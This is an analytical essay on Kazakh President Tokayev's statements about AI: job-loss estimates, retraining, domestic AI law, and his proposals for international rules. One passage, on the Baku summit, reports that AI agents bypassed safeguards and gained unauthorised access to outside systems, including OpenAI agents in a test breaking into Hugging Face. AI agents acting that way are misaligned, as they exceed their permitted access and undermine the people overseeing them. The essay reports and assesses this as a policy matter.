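The Qazaq AI Research University had recently opened when Tokayev spoke at the AI & Digital Bridge forum on 1 October 2026. It is meant to combine teaching with research that industry needs. Under its "AI+X" model, students apply AI in another field, the X. Tokayev named industry, energy, medicine, finance and public administration. The model partly answers Aimagambetov, because graduates should know a second field as well as AI. It is too early to judge the university's results.

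In the same speech, reported in Время's *Касым-Жомарт Токаев выступил на AI & Digital Bridge-2026* (2026), Tokayev said that AI does not replace human intellectual abilities and is only an aid to learning. He argued that the faster technology develops, the more people need critical thinking, a desire for knowledge and a sense of responsibility. This is sound advice for students, because a student who lets AI write every essay will not learn to write. But it is a poor guide to the labour market, where an employer pays for a finished contract or translation and may not care whether a person was involved.

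### How many jobs are at risk?

Officials have given several estimates of AI's effect on jobs, most of them from the labour ministry. Its analysts studied about 1,300 occupations and 9.2 million workers, nearly everyone with a job, according to Astana TV's *Елімізде 9 миллионнан астам жұмыс орны ЖИ әсері бойынша талдаудан өтті* (2026). Parts of the results appeared in The Times of Central Asia, the Atyrau weekly Ак Жайык, the state newspaper Казахстанская правда and *AI Could Replace Up To 400,000 Jobs In Kazakhstan, Labor Ministry Says* (Elgeldina, 2026).

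| Estimate | Workers or jobs | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that AI will change by 2035 | About 4 million | Member of parliament Daniya Yespayeva, citing the ministry, April 2026 |
| Jobs highly exposed to AI | About 1.1 million, or 12% | Labour ministry, June 2026 |
| Jobs that could go within ten years | 300,000–400,000 | Deputy labour minister Yerbol Tuyakbayev, 2026 |
| People in 46 shrinking occupations | About 362,000 | Yespayeva, April 2026 |
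| Jobs facing full automation | Under 1% | Yertaev, June 2026 |
| People in 14 occupations that may vanish | About 49,000 | Yespayeva, April 2026 |

Most of these numbers are consistent, because exposure to AI is much broader than job loss. An accountant can be highly exposed and still keep the job while AI does the bookkeeping. An earlier study, from 2025, by the science ministry and the education analysts Quacquarelli Symonds looked at the benefits of exposure and found that AI could noticeably raise the productivity of about 70% of the workforce.

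Tuyakbayev's figure of 300,000 to 400,000 lost jobs is harder to reconcile with the others. If about 362,000 people work in shrinking occupations, losing that many jobs there would nearly eliminate those occupations. He may have confused the number of people in them with the number who will lose their jobs, or he may expect cuts in other occupations too.

Nurbek's forecast suggests larger job losses. He said that about 700,000 people work as couriers and taxi drivers through apps, and that self-driving vehicles may replace them within a few years. That is nearly twice as many as work in all 46 shrinking occupations. Some of them surely work only part-time, but if he is even half right, the ministry's estimate is too low. His forecast also strengthens Tokayev's complaint about quick earnings, since driving and deliveries are the obvious examples.

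The ministry nevertheless expects employment to grow to 10.7 million by 2035, and argues that technology has eliminated only a few occupations in recent decades, such as lamplighters and lift operators. That history isn't very reassuring, because an occupation can lose most of its workers and still exist, and AI can take over office tasks in hundreds of occupations at once.

### Who the training reaches

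AI-Sana's second stage has room for 100,000 people, about one for every eleven jobs highly exposed to AI. This ratio overstates how many of the affected workers the programme can reach, because its places go to students and most of those workers are not students. The ministry lists office staff, financial analysts, sales and advertising workers and proofreaders among the most exposed, and expects less demand for call-centre operators and couriers. Trade colleges also reach few of these workers, since 79% of their trade students enrolled straight after ninth grade, at about 15.

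AI-Sana may do more for young people about to look for work. The ministry considers workers aged 15 to 24 the most vulnerable, because one in four of them has an entry-level job that is easy to automate. It plans to offer them more subsidised jobs and fast retraining.

The measure most relevant to adults, a National Centre for the Transformation of Professions, gets much less attention than AI-Sana. The government is creating it on Tokayev's instruction, and people are supposed to retrain there on individual plans before they are at risk of losing their jobs. Tuyakbayev said that 186,000 people had already trained for new occupations since the start of 2026, equal to about a sixth of the highly exposed jobs. How much this helps depends on who they were. If most were unemployed people learning a first trade, the training has not yet done much for clerks whose jobs are exposed.

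Retraining also requires a decent guess about which jobs will last. Tuyakbayev named accountants among the workers AI could replace. But according to a forecast that Басенова reported in December 2026, nearly every industry will need accountants. Both may be right, because Tuyakbayev's warning covers ten years and much of the forecast concerns 2027, but together they make it hard for a 40-year-old bookkeeper to plan.

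### Income support

Tokayev proposed no income support for displaced workers in his UN speech, and in the 2025 address he argued against generous benefits in general. He said the government's "short-sighted" social policy had produced more than a hundred types of benefit and a class of "benefit seekers". He asked "why work" when almost every member of a family can receive payments. He blamed a benefit for single-parent families for a sharp rise in divorces, and said inflated payments took money from schools, hospitals and roads.

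Tokayev is right that a hundred overlapping benefits are difficult to run and easy to abuse, and that Kazakhstan needs the schools. His claim about divorce needs more evidence than he gave, since some couples may have separated only on paper. None of these points applies very well to a call-centre operator with ten years of steady work whose employer has just bought an AI system.

Kazakhstan's social insurance already pays people part of their former wages for some months after they lose a formal job. That may be long enough for a short course, but hardly for a clerk to retrain as an electrician. Many couriers have also paid little or nothing into the system. A longer payment that depends on attending a course would largely answer Tokayev's objection, because people who stopped attending would lose it. The new centre for changing professions would be an obvious place to try it.

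## The risks of AI and the rules Tokayev proposes

Unemployment is one of the milder dangers Tokayev sees in AI. Since September 2025 he has also warned of AI weapons, deeper divisions between countries, and a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) that would keep people as pets. In 2025 he mainly called for AI to be ethical and used peacefully, but by October 2026 he wanted a United Nations treaty.

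### The dangers he has named

| Danger | Where and when | Remedy he offered |
|---|---|---|
| AI-powered weapons and cyberattacks | 2025 address; Digital Bridge forum, October 2025 | Peaceful use only |
| Technological, economic and geopolitical divides; ethics that lag behind | UN General Assembly, September 2025 | Collective action and a UN dialogue |
| Manipulation of citizens; loss of cultural diversity | Digital Bridge, October 2025 | Philosophers, sociologists and lawyers working alongside engineers |
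| Capabilities that outrun understanding | Shanghai, July 2026 | Common testing standards and a permanent expert platform |
| Loss of control | CICA summit, Baku, October 2026 | International legal instruments |
| Fraud, disinformation, misuse of personal data, attacks on civilian infrastructure | Moscow, November 2026 | Joint action against criminal use |

Weapons, fraud and manipulation involve people who choose to misuse AI, so police, courts and arms control can address them. Losing control of AI is a harder problem because a system can do damage nobody intended.

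Tokayev's view of control has changed quickly. In *Speech by President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev at the Digital Bridge 2025 International Forum*, Tokayev (2025) said that AI can mimic intelligence but cannot feel, and that human thinking "must always stay ahead of it", though he allowed that things might look very different in ten or twenty years. But AI already outperforms people at many mental tasks, so nobody could keep to that rule. In Shanghai in July 2026, he said instead that AI was advancing faster than people's collective ability to understand, evaluate and govern it, according to Akorda. This describes the problem better, since people can sometimes control things that outperform them. In August he added that even developers do not fully understand the risks, Ак Жайык reported. He is right, because the companies that train large models still can't reliably explain why a model behaves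 as it does.

### The warning in Baku

Tokayev made his most specific claim on 15 October 2026, at the Baku summit of CICA, the Asian security forum that Kazakhstan founded. He said that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had already bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. He warned that such incidents could cause serious failures and raise tension between states. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Puts Forward New Initiatives on Security, Energy and Digital Cooperation* (2026) quotes him in English: "AI development must not outpace humanity's ability to maintain effective control over it."

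Tokayev did not name a case in the passage, which Время published in Russian and Astana TV in Kazakh. His description closely matches a July 2026 break-in, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. His claim is accurate whether or not he meant this case.

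Tokayev's point about tension between states is more speculative but reasonable. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so American courts and officials could deal with the matter. If the agents had got into a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials would have had to decide within hours whether it was an accident or an American attack.

Six weeks later he sounded much less worried. Speaking about unemployment, he told young AI specialists in Moscow on 26 November, "Artificial intelligence is not in principle a threat. These are empty fears," according to the Russian state agency Прайм. He cited a forecast that the world would gain 170 million jobs and lose 90 million by 2030. In his speech at the AI Journey forum the same day, he had said AI was already being used for fraud, disinformation, misuse of personal data and attacks on civilian infrastructure, Брынюк reported.

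On 2 December, at a business awards ceremony, Tokayev said that future generations faced the fate of domestic animals in a "single matrix" run by a superintelligence, or "superbrain". He borrowed the phrase "domestic labradors" from Elon Musk and promised that the people of Kazakhstan would not let this happen to their descendants, according to the Russian political news site APN.

The Moscow remark is consistent with his other statements if he meant only jobs, though "in principle" is a strong phrase for someone who had just asked Asia to keep AI under control. The promise of 2 December is harder to defend, because Kazakhstan has no way to stop a laboratory in California or Hangzhou from building a superintelligence. The site АПН mocked him for concluding that the answer was more digitalisation. The criticism has some merit, because digital skills help a country compete with other countries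 but would be little use against a superintelligence.

### The nuclear comparison

At Digital Bridge in 2025, Tokayev recalled that Kazakhstan had voluntarily renounced nuclear weapons more than thirty years earlier. He said the country was now declaring "with equal conviction" that AI must serve only peaceful purposes. He opposed using AI in the military sphere, in cyberattacks or in any project that might threaten international stability.

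Few countries have as much standing to make this comparison. When the Soviet Union broke up, Kazakhstan inherited about 1,400 strategic warheads, the fourth-largest nuclear arsenal in the world. It also inherited the Semipalatinsk test site, where the Soviet army had carried out more than 450 nuclear tests and exposed people living nearby to radiation. Kazakhstan transferred the last warheads to Russia in 1995.

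Kazakhstan's later nuclear policy may be a better model for AI than its renunciation of nuclear weapons. Since 2019 the country has hosted a reserve of low-enriched uranium owned by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries can buy from this reserve if their normal fuel supply fails, so they have less reason to build enrichment plants that could also make bomb material. A similar arrangement might work for AI, giving poorer countries access to shared computing if they accept agreed safety rules. That would also help narrow the divides Tokayev complained about at the UN.

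Kazakhstan's renunciation of nuclear weapons is a less apt model for AI. Kazakhstan gave up weapons that were on its soil, but it has no advanced military AI to give up, so the new pledge requires very little of it. Moscow also kept control of the launch systems, so the arsenal was much less useful to Kazakhstan than its size suggests. The countries and companies that lead in AI, by contrast, can use all the AI they have and make money from it.

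Verification was also much easier with warheads. Inspectors can count them and watch them being removed, while a language model fits on a few disks and anyone with the files can copy it. The same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army. Inspectors would probably have to start with chips, the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium, because few companies can make the best ones and large numbers of them need big buildings with a lot of electricity.

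In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain gave security assurances to Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Belarus in connection with their giving up nuclear weapons, and Russia later invaded Ukraine. Any government asked to give up an advantage in AI will remember this.

In August 2026 Tokayev cited experts who expect AI tools to replace nuclear weapons entirely in the foreseeable future. This seems unlikely. AI might weaken nuclear deterrence by making submarines easier to find, but a government with advanced AI would probably still keep its warheads. If the experts are right, a ban on military AI is even less likely, since it would require nuclear powers to give up their main deterrent.

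### Peaceful use in practice

Kazakhstan's diplomacy broadly matches Tokayev's words. In December 2024, it was one of 166 states that voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decisions. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Russia and Belarus are Kazakhstan's allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO), so Tokayev has regular opportunities to press them. *Tokayev Highlights AI-Driven Security Risks at CSTO Summit in Moscow* (Haidar, 2026) reported that at the alliance's November 2026 summit he called for stronger information security as AI's influence grows. Russia can accept that much more easily than a limit on its weapons.

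Kazakhstan's army will probably use AI. In 2022 the country agreed with Turkey to assemble Anka military drones at home. Pilots fly these drones from the ground, but drone makers increasingly add AI so that an aircraft can navigate and find targets when jamming cuts the link to its pilot. Tokayev has also told the defence ministry to plan an army reform, mainly to put better-qualified officers in command, according to the Russian site Infox. Read literally, his 2025 rule would bar those officers from using AI even for routine work such as scheduling truck repairs.

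Tokayev may have noticed the problem. In Shanghai he asked only that peace and sustainability guide AI's development, "instead of confrontation or military competition". A country could accept this principle and keep its air force, but the wording is so general that it could also build autonomous weapons.

### The rules at home

Tokayev signed the Law on Artificial Intelligence in November 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It bans AI systems that manipulate people without their knowledge, exploit the weaknesses of vulnerable groups, score citizens on their social behaviour, or read people's emotions without consent. Some bans allow exceptions under other laws. Companies must label AI-made content and tell people when they are dealing with AI. The law also sorts systems by risk and puts the heaviest duties on owners of high-risk ones.

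The Digital Code, which Tokayev signed in January 2026 and took effect that July, is broader and has less to do with AI. It covers data, digital identity, online public services and the rights of people who use them. In October 2025 he said that officials should not ask for the same data twice, and that every rule on dealings between the state and citizens should pass a digital review before approval. He also said the code "cannot be adopted hastily", though he had asked for it to be adopted faster less than a month earlier.

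The law's biggest weakness is that the AI ministry enforces it. Tokayev has called the same ministry the "main driver" of AI's introduction into all spheres of life. An official who has to report how many AI systems the state has launched will be reluctant to shut one down. A regulator outside the ministry's chain of command would be more likely to block one. The fines are also small for a large technology company.

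At the AI & Digital Bridge forum on 1 October 2026, Tokayev said requirements should be "strict, but not excessive" where AI affects people's safety, rights and vital interests, Время reported. He warned that too much regulation would drive promising teams, technology and capital to other countries. The concern is fair for Kazakhstan, whose best-known AI company is already based in San Francisco. But his formula gives little guidance until someone applies it to a case, since nobody supports excessive rules.

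In his 2025 Digital Bridge speech, Tokayev praised a virtual board member at Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund. The virtual member runs on the national supercomputer and the Kazakh model AlemLLM. A human director who approves a disastrous deal can lose the job or end up in court, but software can't, so a named person should answer for its advice. Tokayev also said that smart technologies could analyse "public moods", and later that technology must not become an instrument for manipulating citizens' behaviour and choices. A government could use such analysis to address grievances or to identify the people who hold them. Strict rules would have to cover the state's own systems, where the exceptions in the law matter most.

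Even a perfect Kazakh law would not address the risk of losing control of AI, because the companies that train the most powerful models work abroad. Tokayev therefore needs other countries' help with that risk.

### What the Washington Model is

On 29 September 2026 President Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia had signed. The companies promised strong internal controls, dedicated monitoring, independent outside assessments and board oversight, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Tokayev Seeks to Take Trump's AI 'Washington Model' Global* (2026). They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", so a company that breaks it mainly risks its reputation.

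Tokayev endorsed the accord two days later, and the next day, at the AI Council, he called it the Washington Model. He said that interested countries could consider it for global adoption once experts had studied it, and that it could eventually become the basis of a UN treaty. In Baku he repeated the idea, proposing a UN pact based on the accord.

The accord is arguably a good place to start because the companies that would have to change their behaviour already support it, so diplomats wouldn't need to spend years negotiating basic principles. International rules often begin as voluntary practice, and outside assessments are useful even if nobody can enforce them.

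But the Washington Model is unfinished, and a country that adopted it now would be adopting mostly a list of headings. On 3 December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, more than six weeks after the G20 summit where Tokayev wants to present Kazakhstan's ideas.

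### From a voluntary accord to a treaty

Because a treaty binds states and the accord puts duties on companies, each government would have to pass a law making its own companies comply. Other governments would want to know whether that law worked. The US government may accept an auditor hired by OpenAI, but the Chinese government would be unlikely to trust that auditor, and the US government would be just as unlikely to trust a Chinese one.

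Tokayev's best answer to this is his call, in his Shanghai speech, for common standards for testing and certifying AI systems. If two countries run the same tests, they can compare results without letting inspectors into each other's data centres. This would work for models that companies sell, but it would not reveal a model that a laboratory had trained in secret, which is the kind countries would most need to detect to enforce a treaty on loss of control.

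Washington may not want a treaty. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to establish central control and global governance of AI. An accord that leaves companies to police themselves fits this position, but a treaty based on it would remove that self-policing, which is probably what appeals to the administration most. Ratification would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

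China's consent is just as doubtful. In Shanghai, Tokayev called Xi Jinping "a great leader of historic scale". He said WAICO, the organisation China launched, could become a "vital pillar of a universal AI governance architecture", and offered to host its first meeting and a regional office in Astana. Eleven weeks later he proposed building world rules on an American text. He had also praised Trump, saying in July that Trump's "common-sense policies" matched Kazakhstan's own vision.

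This is normal for a country that borders China and buys American chips. At a meeting on AI, Tokayev said Kazakhstan should support China's proposal on AI governance and "act in our national interest", according to Tengrinews' *No time to relax*. He could also argue that the two projects do different jobs, with WAICO testing systems and training people while a treaty sets duties for companies. But Chinese diplomats would find it hard to sign a "Washington Model" that American companies and an American president agreed without them. Tokayev would lose nothing by dropping the name. Beijing already regulates its AI companies closely, so it might object less to the duties than to foreigners checking whether companies comply.

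### The other forums

Tokayev has more faith in the UN's ability to set AI rules than his other comments would suggest. In August 2026 he said that the Security Council had stopped fulfilling its mission. The General Assembly could adopt a treaty without a Council vote, but the treaty would achieve little if the Council's permanent members did not join it.

In his 2025 speech to the General Assembly, Tokayev welcomed the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments that has no power to make binding rules. At its first session, in July 2026, Kazakhstan's AI minister Zhaslan Madiyev argued for inclusivity and interoperability, meaning that different countries' rules should work together. The Dialogue covers only non-military AI, so it can't address Tokayev's call to keep AI out of armies.

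In Baku he also proposed making AI the sixth area of CICA's work, alongside military-political matters, new threats, the economy, the environment and human contacts. CICA has 28 members, including China, Russia and India, but the United States is only an observer, so CICA can't set rules for most of the leading AI companies. It could do something more modest but still useful, such as setting up a hotline for cases like the one he described. A government whose systems were attacked by an AI agent could then quickly ask the country the agent came from what had happened.

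He told the same summit that "the era of declarations of intent is coming to an end". That month he also proposed a declaration on the responsible use of AI by Azerbaijan and the Central Asian states. At the meeting where he proposed it, he said that governments had carried out only a small part of more than 200 regional initiatives since 2018, the Azerbaijani site Vesti.az reported.

### Kazakhstan as host

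Tokayev told the UN in 2025 that middle powers, countries with some influence but no claim to dominance, can act as bridges when the major powers are divided. The argument is fairly strong for AI, because Kazakhstan has working ties with Washington, Beijing and Moscow and has no leading AI company to protect. It also has experience as a host, having held talks on Iran's nuclear programme in 2013 and on Syria from 2017. On 6 November 2026, Astana held a summit of the Aqaba Process, a Jordanian security initiative, which discussed AI.

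The Iranian talks also show that a host may achieve little. The two rounds in Almaty ended without a deal, and the breakthrough came later, after Iran had elected a new president and American and Iranian officials had met secretly in Oman. Great powers can also meet to discuss AI without a host. In late November 2026 Tokayev congratulated Vladimir Putin on a declaration that the "Big Three" great powers had adopted at a summit in China.

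Kazakhstan would be more useful if it brought a proposal that other countries had not thought of or could not make. On 2 October Tokayev told the members of the AI Council to prepare concrete ideas for an international initiative before the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. The American hosts have included new technologies and lighter regulation among their themes, so it will be hard to win support there for a binding treaty. Common tests and a way to report AI incidents across borders would require much less of the United States and China, and would address the danger he described in Baku.
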